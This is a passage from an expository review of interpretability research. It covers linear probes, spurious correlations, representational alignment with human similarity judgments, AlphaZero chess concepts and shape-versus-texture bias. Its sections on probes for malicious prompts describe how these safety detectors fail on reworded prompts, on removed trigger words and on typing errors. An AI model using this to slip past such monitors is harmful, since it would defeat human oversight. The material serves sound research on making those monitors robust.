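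The ordinary probe's accuracy fell from 83 to 55 per cent, not far above chance, when the images had new backgrounds. The accuracy of probes trained on outlines fell only from 63 to 59 per cent. These probes tended to respond to features spread over the whole object, such as the shiny metal of a car, which other objects also have. The ordinary probes relied more on wheels and road, which identify cars well in ordinary photographs. Averaging the directions of the two pooled probes kept the full accuracy and recovered part of the alignment.

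The drop in hard accuracy probably overstates the reliance on backgrounds. A horse pasted onto an unrelated picture is unlike anything in the network's training data, so the network may encode the horse itself less well. Even the best probe reached only 61 per cent. Measuring how well ResNet-50 itself classifies the altered pictures would help to separate poorer encoding from reliance on backgrounds.

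Ordinary probes and those trained on outlines also kept improving on the altered pictures as the number of positive training examples rose to 250, but difference of means did not. If 99 of 100 horses stand on grass, the average still strongly reflects the grass, whereas logistic regression can adjust its boundary to fit the one exception.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also warn that later layers may raise a probe's accuracy while lowering its alignment. They used a sensitivity test, introduced by Kim and colleagues with concept activation vectors, that measures how often moving activations along a direction raises the probability of a class. In the layer they mainly studied, the direction for "dog" raised the probability of dog-breed classes about 70 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for most unrelated classes. In several late layers, the dog breeds no longer stood out.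 They attribute this to poor alignment, because concepts usually become easier to separate in deeper layers. They did not calculate their three measures layer by layer, so the warning is plausible but unconfirmed. If it is right, choosing the layer with the highest accuracy could mean choosing a less aligned probe.

### Malicious prompts and telling words

In language models, the wording of a prompt is the closest counterpart to the background of a photograph. Many companies and researchers use probes to detect malicious requests, and often train them on harmful requests from one collection and harmless requests from another. The two collections differ in style as well as harmfulness.

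Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained linear probes of this kind on the last layer of Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. Accuracy was above 98 per cent on held-out prompts from the training collections but fell sharply on collections the probes had not seen. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B detected 41.7 per cent of the harmful requests in one new collection and 29 per cent in another. One probe on a larger Gemma model detected none. These new collections contained only harmful requests, so the low detection rates could reflect either a badly placed cut-off or a failure to rank harmful prompts above harmless ones.

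The next experiments tested the influence of wording more directly. A classifier given only counts of words and short phrases was more than 95 per cent accurate on most of the original combinations of data. Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request with something harmless while keeping its grammar and length, so that a request for instructions to make a bomb became one for instructions to make bread. All these cleaned prompts should be classified as harmless, but the Llama probe did so for only 20.6 per cent of those adapted from the AdvBench collection.

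When GPT-4o rephrased the cleaned prompts and kept their harmless meaning, the same probe classified 96 per cent correctly, so it had relied heavily on the form of the requests. Individual words also affected its classifications. Its false positive rate was between 40 and 80 per cent on harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process (a running computer program).

A second paper, *The Illusion of Intent* (2026), removed the most telling words from the prompts, and the probe's AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level. Below 0.10, the probe ranks the harmless prompt as more malicious in roughly 90% or more of the pairs of one malicious and one harmless prompt, so reversing its scores would give an AUROC above 0.90.

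A probe this consistently wrong must still be detecting some difference between the two groups. For example, suppose its score depends mainly on words typical of malicious prompts but also rises slightly with prompt length, and the malicious prompts are shorter. Once those words are gone, length determines the ranking, so the harmless prompts score higher.

Removing words is an imperfect test. A request to build a bomb may no longer be malicious without the word "bomb", in which case even a well-aligned probe should lower its score. *The Illusion of Intent* therefore adds a test in which malicious and harmless prompts use the same vocabulary and differ only in intent. Standard probes showed further weaknesses on this test.

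Wang and colleagues call the reliance on surface patterns "inherent to the probing paradigm". They found the same failure with logistic regression and a small neural network, and at the first, middle and last layers. But all these probes learned from datasets in which style predicted the label, so training did little to make them use anything else. The results therefore show what probes learn from such data but don't establish what the activations contain.

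They also asked the language models directly whether prompts were harmful, and the models answered correctly at least 96.5 per cent of the time. They conclude that the models understand harmfulness and the probes fail to use this knowledge. But they used the original collections, in which the wording reveals the answer, so the test doesn't show that the models would do better than the probes on the cleaned prompts.

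### Hard negatives

The simplest remedy is to train on hard negatives, which are negative examples that share the misleading features, such as empty pastures for a horse probe. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) explains that if the positives and negatives come from different classes, the concept direction mixes the concept with whatever else distinguishes the classes. A stripe probe trained on striped cushions should therefore use plain cushions as negatives.

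Direct evidence that hard negatives work is limited. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues only propose them for future work. They did try a related repair, which subtracts from the ordinary direction v its overlap with the false-positive direction u:

v − (u·v) u

Road and vegetation became far less prominent in the images that matched the new direction for "car". The subtraction would also remove any real feature of cars that the two directions share.

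In language models, adding hard negatives has not been enough. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) studied probes that detect requests about chemical and biological weapons. Earlier training data included many harmless texts about biology and chemistry, but the probes still raised false alarms over technical terms. He and colleagues attribute this to the way the probes combined scores across a text, which let a few high-scoring words determine the result.

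### Pooling

For pictures, pooling improved the ordinary probe's accuracy, hard accuracy and segmentation score, as the table shows. It also made probes much less likely to rely on the upper corners, because a pooled probe can't give those positions their own weights. Some reliance remained, however. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues suspect that the network's activations mark the edges of a picture, which would give even a pooled probe some information about position.

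A probe by He and colleagues averages its scores over windows of 16 tokens, then averages the eight highest-scoring windows. During training, a penalty discourages uneven scores in harmless texts. At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, the share of harmful texts it detected was 35.55 per cent higher than for strong earlier probes. On more general high-stakes conversations, the gains were about one percentage point or less on a related measure. Because the windows overlap, one high-scoring word can appear in all eight, so a high average does not require eight independent pieces of evidence.

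Pooling also makes probes more robust to small changes in a text. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) added ordinary typing errors to prompts, such as a neighbouring key or a full stop in place of a question mark. There were about three per message, mostly near the end. Their probe on Llama-3.1-8B read only the last token of the user's message. At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, the errors reduced the share of malicious prompts it detected from 97.4 to 85.4 per cent. AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993, so looking at AUROC alone would have hidden the problem.

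A typing error rotated the activation vector at the affected token by 43 to 56 degrees, but the effect had mostly faded ten tokens later. Averaging the activations of the last 16 tokens cut the loss from 12 percentage points to 0.9. When every second word had an error, averaging still left a loss of 4.5 points because few tokens were far from an error. For errors near the end of the message, appending a short fixed text and reading the activations there reduced the loss to 0.6 points. Heavy misspelling also changed the model's own answers to some prompts, so errors that are harmless to a human reader can still affect the model.

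### Contrast pairs

The two inputs in a contrast pair differ, as far as possible, only in the concept being probed. Abdelwahab and colleagues built such pairs from templates. XSTest, a collection of 450 prompts, applies the idea to alarming words by pairing harmless questions about killing a computer process with harmful ones about killing a person.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) describes probes trained on XSTest and tested on types of prompt left out of training. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.93 on four models, compared with 0.73 for the best text-only classifier. This is evidence that probes for harmful requests can do more than count keywords.

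The probes' advantage over the text classifier shrank when Tsatsos tested them on prompts from another source, OR-Bench, which contains toxic prompts and harmless prompts that sound harmful. The probes scored 0.67 to 0.84, depending on the model, and the classifier scored 0.64. At their default cut-off, the probes flagged 29 to 42 per cent of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful, but at most 3 per cent of everyday instructions. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly detect whether a prompt sounds harmful.

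*The Illusion of Intent* reports a preliminary pilot in which training on pairs with shared vocabulary made probes substantially more robust. The same idea can be applied to features other than vocabulary. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) introduces tests in which truth conflicts with a feature that usually accompanies it. In one, the prompt asks for the sum of 7 and 6, written in square brackets. The correct answer appears in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets, so a probe that detects instruction-following instead of truth will score the wrong answer as more truthful.

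One further test checks whether a probe tracks truth or how likely the answer is, and another checks whether it tracks truth or what a fictional character believes. Eight earlier probes each failed at least one of the three tests. A new probe passed all three, but its training data already included answers that conflict with an instruction, which made the test with brackets easier for it than for the earlier probes.

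### Varied sources

Training a probe on many collections makes it harder for the probe to rely on the style of any one of them. With too few collections, this reliance can be severe. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a probe trained on one kind of lie had an AUROC of about 0.28 on another set of statements, whereas training on all kinds gave high scores on every set.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tested whether varied data alone makes a probe follow the intended concept, using 18 collections of malicious and harmless prompts. When Fomin split the prompts at random, a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B reached an AUROC of 0.996. When Fomin held out one collection at a time for testing, the combined AUROC was 0.912. Across four models, the gap between the two methods ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points. Eleven of the collections were entirely malicious or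 entirely harmless, so recognising the collection was often enough to get the label right. A separate classifier could identify a prompt's collection from the activations with 96.6 per cent accuracy.

To find the features responsible, Fomin trained a probe on the output of a sparse autoencoder and compared each feature's weight before and after leaving out a collection:

r = minᵢ ( w⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / w )

Here w is the weight with all collections and w⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is the weight without collection i. If a feature's weight falls from 2.0 to 0.2 when a set of company emails is removed, r is at most 0.1, which suggests that the feature mainly helped to recognise those emails. Between 28 and 44 per cent of the most important features depended on particular collections like this. Giving some examples more weight, balancing the classes and removing the directions that identify a collection all failed to close the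 gap. Removing those directions may fail because they partly overlap with the directions that indicate harm.

Testing on data from new sources can also expose shortcuts that researchers built into their own datasets. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Safety Probes*, found that their original prompts contained item numbers that correlated with the labels, and that the same requests appeared in both the training and the test data. In a follow-up study that corrected both faults, their probes for harmful requests scored 0.873 to 0.886 on prompts labelled by an outside source, compared with 0.607 for a classifier based on words. In another of their experiments on unsafe behaviour, the length of a Llama model's response alone gave an AUROC of 0.995. A probe could hardly improve on that, and a high score would not have shown that it was tracking safety rather than length.

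### Correlations that nobody has tested

All these remedies depend on somebody noticing a correlation first. Replacing backgrounds exposes a probe that relies on grass, but not one that relies on the texture of saddles. Varied sources help with unnoticed correlations only if those correlations differ between sources. If every collection of harmful requests consists mainly of direct commands, leaving out one collection at a time won't reveal a probe that detects commands.

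Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues suggest training language probes to ignore spelling and capitalization, but point out that robustness to a change is no longer informative if the probe was trained on that change. Full alignment may be impossible for a linear probe if the layer doesn't encode the concept linearly, and none of their probes was fully aligned.

Abstract concepts are harder to check than objects because they have no outline. Abdelwahab and colleagues came closest to a segmentation score for text. They wrote 32-sentence stories in which a concept such as ambition appears only in the two sentences that link the paragraphs, and applied the probe after every word. In the example they show, the output rose above 0.5 at words implying ambition and fell again afterwards. This shows where in the text the probe responds, but it may be responding to vocabulary that the ambition sentences share.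 Testing for that would require sentences with similar vocabulary that don't express ambition.

Even a probe that ranks prompts well may need a new cut-off for each source of prompts. Tsatsos set a cut-off that caught 90 per cent of the harmful prompts in XSTest, but the same cut-off caught only between 19 and 34 per cent of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench.

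## Comparing the network's categories with people's

A layer can place a zebra closer to a striped cushion than to a horse even when probes accurately read stripes, legs and fur from it. Testing one concept at a time would not reveal this placement, because it depends on how much each concept contributes to the distances between items. Representational alignment is how closely a network's similarities between items match human similarity judgments. Researchers measure it to find out whether a network groups things as people do, and whether networks' groupings become more human-like as they get better at their tasks.

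### The odd-one-out test

In an odd-one-out test, a person looks at three pictures and picks the one least like the other two. Researchers can derive an answer to the same question from a network's activations:

1. Record the activations for the three pictures at one layer, which gives three vectors.
2. Compute the similarity of each pair. The usual measure is cosine similarity, (x·y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖), which depends on the angle between two vectors and not on their lengths.
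3. Find the most similar pair. The remaining picture is the network's odd one out.
4. Check whether the person picked the same picture.

Odd-one-out accuracy is the share of triplets for which the two answers match.

Suppose a layer has two activations, one that responds mainly to stripes and one that responds to animals. A zebra produces (4, 2), a horse (1, 2) and a striped cushion (4, 0).

| Pair | Similarity | Similarity after doubling the second activation |
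|---|---|---|
| Zebra and cushion | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| Zebra and horse | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Horse and cushion | 0.45 | 0.24 |

The zebra and the cushion are the closest pair, so the network's odd one out is the horse. Most people would pick the cushion. Yet the layer encodes which pictures show animals, and a linear probe could decode this from the second activation alone. Doubling that activation makes the zebra and the horse the closest pair, so the network's odd one out becomes the cushion, as it would be for most people.

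### Better classifiers are not consistently closer to people

Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) applied this test to dozens of image networks in *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*. They compared the networks' choices with 1.46 million answers that Hebart and colleagues had gathered from 5,301 people, using THINGS, a collection of pictures of 1,854 kinds of object. Guessing gives an accuracy of 33.3 per cent, and the highest achievable accuracy is only 67.2 per cent because people often disagree with each other. A knife, a table and a candelabra, for example, have no obvious odd one out, though nearly everyone would pick the candelabra if the other two were a cat and a dog.

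These are the results for five of the networks, in per cent. The last column gives the accuracy after a linear transformation fitted to human answers.

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Odd-one-out accuracy | After transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, an early image classifier | 56.5 | 50.5 | 53.8 |
| VGG-16, a later classifier | 71.6 | 52.1 | 55.9 |
| ViT-B/16, trained on ImageNet | 77.7 | 38.3 | 50.5 |
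| CLIP ViT-L/14, trained on pictures with captions | 83.9 | 46.7 | 60.6 |
| ViT-G/14, trained on about three billion pictures | 89.0 | 53.9 | 61.2 |

AlexNet is by far the worst of the five networks at classifying ImageNet photographs, but its unaltered activations match people's choices better than those of two much stronger networks. Across all the networks, the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and odd-one-out accuracy was only 0.099. Better ImageNet classifiers scored higher when Muttenthaler and colleagues built triplets from the official categories of another picture collection instead of from human judgements, so the format of the test does not explain the weak correlation.

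The training objective affected how well a network matched human judgements much more than its number of weights or its architecture, neither of which made a consistent difference. Two versions of ResNet-50 trained with different objectives both classified about 78 per cent of ImageNet correctly, but one scored 52.8 per cent on the odd-one-out test and the other 45.8. The overall pattern was the same in two further sets of human judgements, in which people arranged pictures on a screen so that similar ones were close together.

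### What a linear transformation recovers

Muttenthaler and colleagues then fitted a square table of weights W to each network. It replaces each activation vector x with Wx, and the similarity of two pictures becomes

S(a, b) = (Wxₐ)·(Wx_b)

The model turns these similarities into probabilities. For pictures i, j and k, the probability that i and j are the closest pair, which makes k the odd one out, is

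exp(S(i, j)) / [ exp(S(i, j)) + exp(S(i, k)) + exp(S(j, k)) ]

Training adjusts W to maximize the probability of the answers people gave, with a penalty on large weights. The test triplets contained only objects absent from the training triplets.

The transformation raised accuracy substantially, to between 60 and 61.5 per cent for all the networks trained on captions or on the three billion pictures. It also brought the networks closer to people on the two sets of arranged pictures, although it had been fitted only to THINGS answers, so it had captured something more general than the habits of one group of participants in one task.

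W can stretch, shrink and mix directions in activation space, as doubling the "animal" activation does in the zebra example, but it cannot add information about a picture. The improvement therefore shows that the layer already held relevant information, but that its original distances weighted this information differently than people do. A low odd-one-out score is thus weak evidence that a network lacks human concepts. However, the human answers used to fit W, not the network, determine which directions get more weight.

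Reweighting worked better for some concepts than for others. Muttenthaler and colleagues compared concepts using VICE, a model that describes each object by 45 dimensions inferred from people's choices, such as whether it is related to food. They kept only the triplets that VICE predicted correctly, which raised the highest achievable accuracy to 100 per cent, and sorted them by the dimension that the two most similar objects shared most strongly. Networks did well on food and animals but poorly on sports equipment and royal objects, especially if they were trained only on ImageNet.

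They also fitted linear probes to predict each object's value on each dimension. For most networks, r² exceeded 0.7 on the dimensions that mattered most to people's choices and was lower for less important ones. Where a linear probe also fails, a different weighting alone cannot explain the mismatch. The study did not test whether the networks encode the dimensions nonlinearly.

### A good fit may not identify the most human-like network

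A transformation with many weights can make very different networks look equally human. For a layer with 2,048 units, W has about 4.2 million. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, measured how serious this problem is with an expanded THINGS data set:

1. They fitted a transformation for each of 20 image networks, using 4.5 million human answers.
2. They used one of the fitted networks to generate artificial answers, with as much random variation as people's answers have.
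3. They fitted all 20 networks to the artificial answers from scratch.
4. They checked whether the network that had generated the answers predicted new ones best.

The procedure identified the correct network less than half the time with 100,000 artificial answers, and less than 80 per cent of the time with 4.2 million. Picking a network at random would be right 5 per cent of the time. The mistakes were systematic, with one version of CLIP often coming first when another network had generated the answers. Networks whose distances had changed most during the original fit tended to be harder to identify.

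On the real human answers, several networks came close to the ceiling, and none was significantly better than the rest. Simpler transformations, such as one that only rescales each activation, made the networks easier to tell apart but predicted people's choices less well. A high score after a flexible transformation is therefore weak evidence that the network organises pictures as people do, though it is good evidence about what a layer contains. Avitan and Golan recommend testing with pictures chosen so that the networks' predictions differ.

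### Similarity depends on context and level of detail

A single set of weights may also be the wrong target, because people weigh features differently in different contexts. Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, give the example of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. A model with fixed similarities picked the dog as the odd one out, presumably because the other two are vehicles. People who were shown a picture of a deer as context picked the canoe. Born and colleagues therefore computed a separate table of weights from each context picture, which improved accuracy by up to 15 per cent over a model with fixed weights.

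The participants in that data set chose the two pictures most like a central picture, such as the deer, from a set of eight, rather than picking an odd one out. Born and colleagues then built triplets from these choices. Because participants had to compare every picture with the central one, context probably matters more in these data than in an ordinary odd-one-out test.

Which network or layer best matches people can depend on how similarity is measured. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that the last layers of a network best matched people's answers in the THINGS dataset. In earlier studies, people judged how much a distorted picture resembled the original, and the middle layers of small networks matched those judgements best. Research on classification errors found that training on more data makes a network's mistakes somewhat more human-like, without necessarily making its activations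 a better match for brain recordings.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, compared several measures on six vision transformers, a widely used kind of image network. They used sparse autoencoders to extract features and asked people to click where a feature would be active in a new picture. A network's interpretability score was higher when people located its features more accurately. The table shows how this score correlated with the networks' other properties.

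| Property | Correlation with interpretability |
|---|---|
| Broad similarity judgements (THINGS) | 0.84 |
| Fine-grained similarity judgements, first data set | −0.41 |
| Fine-grained similarity judgements, second data set | 0.20 |
| Reliance on the same regions of a picture as people | 0.14 |
| ImageNet accuracy | −0.48 |

Only the first correlation was statistically significant, so the negative values are compatible with no relationship. A network can therefore rank high on one measure of human alignment and low on another, and a claim that a network is "human-like" needs to specify the measure. The evidence for the positive result is limited, because Colin and colleagues tested many correlations on only six networks.

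### Language models and typical members of a category

People's categories have internal structure as well as boundaries. Robins and penguins are both birds, but most people consider robins more typical. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) tested language models for both properties. They digitised data from three classic psychology studies from the 1970s, covering 1,049 items in 34 categories, and compared the data with more than 40 models of up to 72 billion weights.

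To compare category boundaries, they clustered the items by the models' vectors, using as many clusters as there were human categories. They measured the overlap with adjusted mutual information, which is about 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical groupings. The average score was about 0.45 for the word vectors that enter the first layer and about 0.55 at each model's best layer. BERT-large, with only 340 million weights, scored 0.60, at least as high as models a hundred times its size. As with image networks, then, greater size did not bring language models closer to people's categories.

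Shani and colleagues compared people's typicality ratings with the cosine similarity between each item and the name of its category, such as "robin" and "bird". At the input layer, the rank correlation was 0.38 for BERT but below 0.15 for most models that generate text. The correlation was weaker still at the layers that best matched human category boundaries.

They conclude that the models miss the fine structure of human concepts, but the result supports only the narrower claim that typicality has little influence on these particular distances. They did not fit a transformation to the human ratings, so typicality could be present with a low weight, like the animal feature in the zebra example. They also could not test closed models, whose activations are not public, so the result does not cover the strongest models of the time.

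Their most striking claim is that language models compress concepts more efficiently than people do. For a grouping C of the items X, they add the information needed to specify an item's group to the average squared distance between each item's vector e and the centre ē of its group:

L = I(X; C) + (1/|X|) Σ ‖e − ē‖²

Lower values count as more efficient, and the models' clusters scored lower than the human categories. But the clustering method, k-means, minimises these squared distances between the model's vectors. The human categories came from people who never saw those vectors, so the comparison favours the models' clusters. It is therefore weak evidence that people and language models follow different strategies.

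### Do capable networks converge?

Task performance may still make networks more alike. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks with different data, objectives and even types of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. It gives three reasons: fewer representations can support many tasks than a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and training favours simple solutions.

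Huh and colleagues' main measure takes an item's nearest neighbours in each of two networks and computes the share that both sets have in common. Among 78 image networks, those that solved more tasks resembled each other more. To compare an image network with a language model, Huh and colleagues gave the image network a set of pictures and the language model their captions. Better language models had more neighbours in common with the image networks, but the highest score was only 0.16 out of 1. With ten neighbours per item, that is an average of 1.6 in common, which is still well above the chance score of about 0.01 for a set of 1,024 pictures.

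*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that network size distorts some of these comparisons. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the similarities between all pairs of items in one network with those in another. For a fixed number of items, the CKA score rises with the number of activations per layer, even for unrelated data. Researchers also often report the best match among all pairs of layers, and a deeper network has more chances to produce a high score by luck.

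To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the pictures, and repeated the whole analysis many times, including the search for the best pair of layers. If τ is the score that shuffled data exceed only about 5 per cent of the time, the calibrated score is

(observed score − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if the observed score is below τ. After calibration, the correlation between CKA and the language models' capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For shared neighbours, it stayed near 0.85. They conclude that capable networks increasingly agree on which items are close to each other, but not on the distances between them.

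This correction is disputed. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that calibrating a maximum over layers can remove the trend in CKA, so they regard convergence of the overall arrangement as an open question. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming" but notes that researchers disagree about what the networks are converging to. Shared architecture can also produce high similarity without any learning. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), untrained language models had a CKA of 0.864 with each other, compared with 0.612 for trained ones.

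Networks could become more like each other without becoming more like people, since they could all differ from people in the same way. Huh and colleagues make one direct comparison with people, finding that distances between colours in language models resemble those people perceive, and more closely in larger models. But colour is a favourable case, and their main experiments compare networks only with each other.

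The results on convergence and on the odd-one-out test may also concern similarity at different scales. Shared neighbours depend on the most similar items, whereas three random objects from THINGS usually have little in common. Networks could therefore become more alike in which butterflies they treat as similar, yet still differ from people on whether a knife belongs with a table or a candelabra. Colin and colleagues cite evidence that image networks match people's fine-grained judgements uniformly well and their broad judgements less well, which fits this explanation.

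### Chess concepts without a human name

A network whose categories differ from people's may have useful concepts that people lack. Ordinary probes need human labels, so they cannot find these concepts. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched for such concepts in AlphaZero by using its own choices in place of human labels.

Schut and colleagues took the continuation that AlphaZero's search procedure preferred and several that it rejected, and looked for a sparse direction v that scored the preferred one at least as high at every step:

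minimise Σ |vⱼ| subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every step t

Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations at step t of a preferred and a rejected continuation. For plans that avoid something, such as the loss of a piece, they reversed the inequality. They used only positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, because such positions were likely to involve knowledge the network acquired late in training.

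Two filters then removed most of the directions. The first tested whether a concept could be taught. Schut and colleagues trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that exemplified the concept, then measured how often it chose the final version's move in new positions of the same kind. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the directions. The second filter kept directions that were easier to reconstruct from activations on AlphaZero's own games than from activations on human games, and removed 27.1 per cent of those that remained. Passing the second filter suggests that a concept is rare in human play, though some human players may still know it.

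Four grandmasters then tried to solve puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The reported percentages correspond to these numbers of puzzles:

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
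| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Together, the four players' correct answers rose from 13 out of 52 to 24. All four improved, but the fourth by only one puzzle. They solved different puzzles before and after, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the difficulty may have varied. All four also saw AlphaZero's solutions, so we can't tell from the scores whether they learned a concept or got used to AlphaZero's style or to this kind of puzzle. This is encouraging evidence that people can learn from such concepts, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

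In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, which provoked a pawn move that weakened the position around Black's king, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour made a later queen sacrifice possible. The grandmaster called the idea "clever" and solved none of four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of four after it. With another concept, which involved gaining space instead of winning back material, a player found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but missed AlphaZero's move in a puzzle afterwards.

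Schut and colleagues suspect that AlphaZero differs from human players mainly in its priorities. Players learn rules of thumb, such as bringing the king to safety early, whereas AlphaZero learned from its own games and applies such principles more flexibly. Of the known concepts they compared with the bishop concept, space and recapturing pieces had the strongest links to it. The grandmasters may therefore have learned a new way to weigh and combine familiar ideas rather than a concept entirely new to chess.

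## Testing whether the network uses the concept

A layer can encode a concept that probes can easily decode, and even group items by it as people do, without the concept having any effect on the network's answers. For example, predicting AlphaZero's evaluation from human concepts did not show whether the network used them. To test whether a network uses a concept, researchers have to change the input or the activations and measure whether the answer changes.

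### Shape against texture

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs Are Biased Towards Texture*, changed the input by making 1,280 pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. People and four image networks assigned each picture to one of 16 kinds of object. Among the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9 per cent of the time, AlexNet 42.9 per cent and ResNet-50 22.1 per cent. All four networks had correctly classified the original pictures of the objects and textures, so they could recognise the cat and the elephant skin separately.

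Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) found in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* that the networks encode more about shape than these results might suggest. They fitted separate linear probes for shape and texture to the activations that the same kind of picture produces. Guessing gives an accuracy of 6.25 per cent. Their versions of the two networks were trained on pictures cropped around the centre, which makes networks rely somewhat more on shape than usual.

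| Network | Network names the shape | Network names the texture | Probe reads the shape | Probe reads the texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, convolutional layers | 19.3% | 32.1% | 77.9% | 65.6% |
| ResNet-50, before the final averaging | 16.3% | 41.1% | 66.2% | 80.9% |

When pictures combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, probes of AlexNet's convolutional layers, which come before its final classification layers, identified shape more accurately than texture. Yet the network itself classified the pictures by texture more often than by shape. The probes for shape were trained on these pictures with the shape as the correct answer. The network was trained on ordinary photographs, where shape and texture agree, so nothing in its training favoured shape when the two conflict.

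The comparison between the two probe columns is less reliable. The pictures use ten examples of each shape but only three of each texture, and some textures may be hard to recognise. People whom Geirhos and colleagues told to judge by texture were right only 14.2 per cent of the time.

Some of the shape information disappears near the output. The probes' accuracy for shape fell through the last layers of AlexNet and, in ResNet-50, at the step that averages each unit's activations over the picture. Hermann and colleagues suggest that the classification layers remove shape information. In ResNet-50, the averaging also discards the positions of features and leaves the probe with far fewer activations, and both may contribute to the drop.

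*Shape or Texture* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021) estimated what share of the dimensions in each stage of ResNet-50 respond to shape, by comparing pictures with the same outline and different textures. The share rose from 12.5 per cent in the first stage to 17.0 per cent in the last, where an estimated 349 of 2,048 dimensions responded to shape and 692 to texture. This does not necessarily conflict with the loss that Hermann and colleagues found, because the two studies compared different points in the network and Hermann and colleagues did not limit shape to outline.

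Training can change how much a network uses shape. Geirhos and colleagues gave every ImageNet picture the style of a random painting, so that texture no longer predicted the object, and trained a new ResNet-50 on these pictures. It chose the shape 81 per cent of the time. Islam and colleagues estimated that the same kind of training raised the number of shape dimensions from 349 to 536. The training nearly quadrupled the network's reliance on shape but increased its estimated encoding of shape by about half.

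### Properties that cannot help with the task

AlexNet uses shape to some extent, but Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, studied properties that could not help a network at all. They trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They trained one group only on the 69,652 pairs in which the main verbs of both sentences are in the past tense, so tense could not help predict the answer. They trained a second group on the same number of ordinary pairs, then probed both groups for tense using sentences in the past and the present.

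In one type of network, the probe for tense was 82.8 per cent accurate when the network had been trained on the past tense alone and 82.9 per cent accurate after ordinary training. Guessing gives 50 per cent. Results were similar for whether the subject or object was singular or plural. The probe's training and test sentences used different words for the property being probed, so memorising those words cannot explain its accuracy.

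Much of the information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had been pretrained on other texts. When Ravichander and colleagues trained the same type of network on all the pairs but started from random word vectors, the probe's accuracy for tense fell from 82.5 to 61.4 per cent. But even with random word vectors, the probe's accuracy was 63.1 per cent for networks trained only on the past tense, about the same as for those trained on ordinary pairs.

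They also trained networks to decide whether two strings of letters begin with the same letter, and inserted the letter *c* at random into half of the strings. The *c* was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could detect it with accuracy well above chance. Smaller networks encoded it less accurately. Training puts little pressure on a network with spare capacity to discard harmless information, so a probe can score well even if the network doesn't use the information it detects.

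### Concept sensitivity scores

Testing a network by changing its input requires examples that differ in only one concept, and researchers cannot always produce them. They can instead change the network's activations along a concept direction found by a probe. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) discusses a network that labels people in pictures as doctors. Moving the activations along a direction for "woman" might show whether that concept affected the label, which a map of the most influential pixels would not show.

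Kim and colleagues consider an infinitely small step. Let h be the activations for a picture x, g(h) the score that the later layers compute for a class such as zebra, and v the direction for stripes. The picture's concept sensitivity is

S(x) = lim_{ε→0} [ g(h + εv) − g(h) ] / ε = ∇g(h)·v

where ∇g(h) lists how fast the class score changes with each activation. Their summary score is the share of zebra pictures for which S is positive. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) describes another version, which averages S over the pictures. The two can disagree. If four zebra pictures have sensitivities of 0.8, 0.3, 0.1 and −2.0, the share is 75 per cent but the average is −0.2. Since any set of pictures yields a direction, researchers also calculate scores for random pictures and use a statistical test to check that the concept's score differs from them.

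Because the step is so small, the score can miss a concept that matters. For example, if the zebra score has levelled off, making the stripes slightly weaker won't change it, but removing them altogether might change the network's answer.

The sensitivity score also depends on which direction the probe found, because it tests only that direction. When many directions separate the training pictures perfectly and nothing penalises large weights, the training algorithm determines which one the probe finds. In the study by Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, two common algorithms gave significantly different directions.

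### Deleting one direction

A larger intervention removes the concept direction from the activations. If w is the direction scaled to length one, the new activations are

h′ = h − (w·h) w

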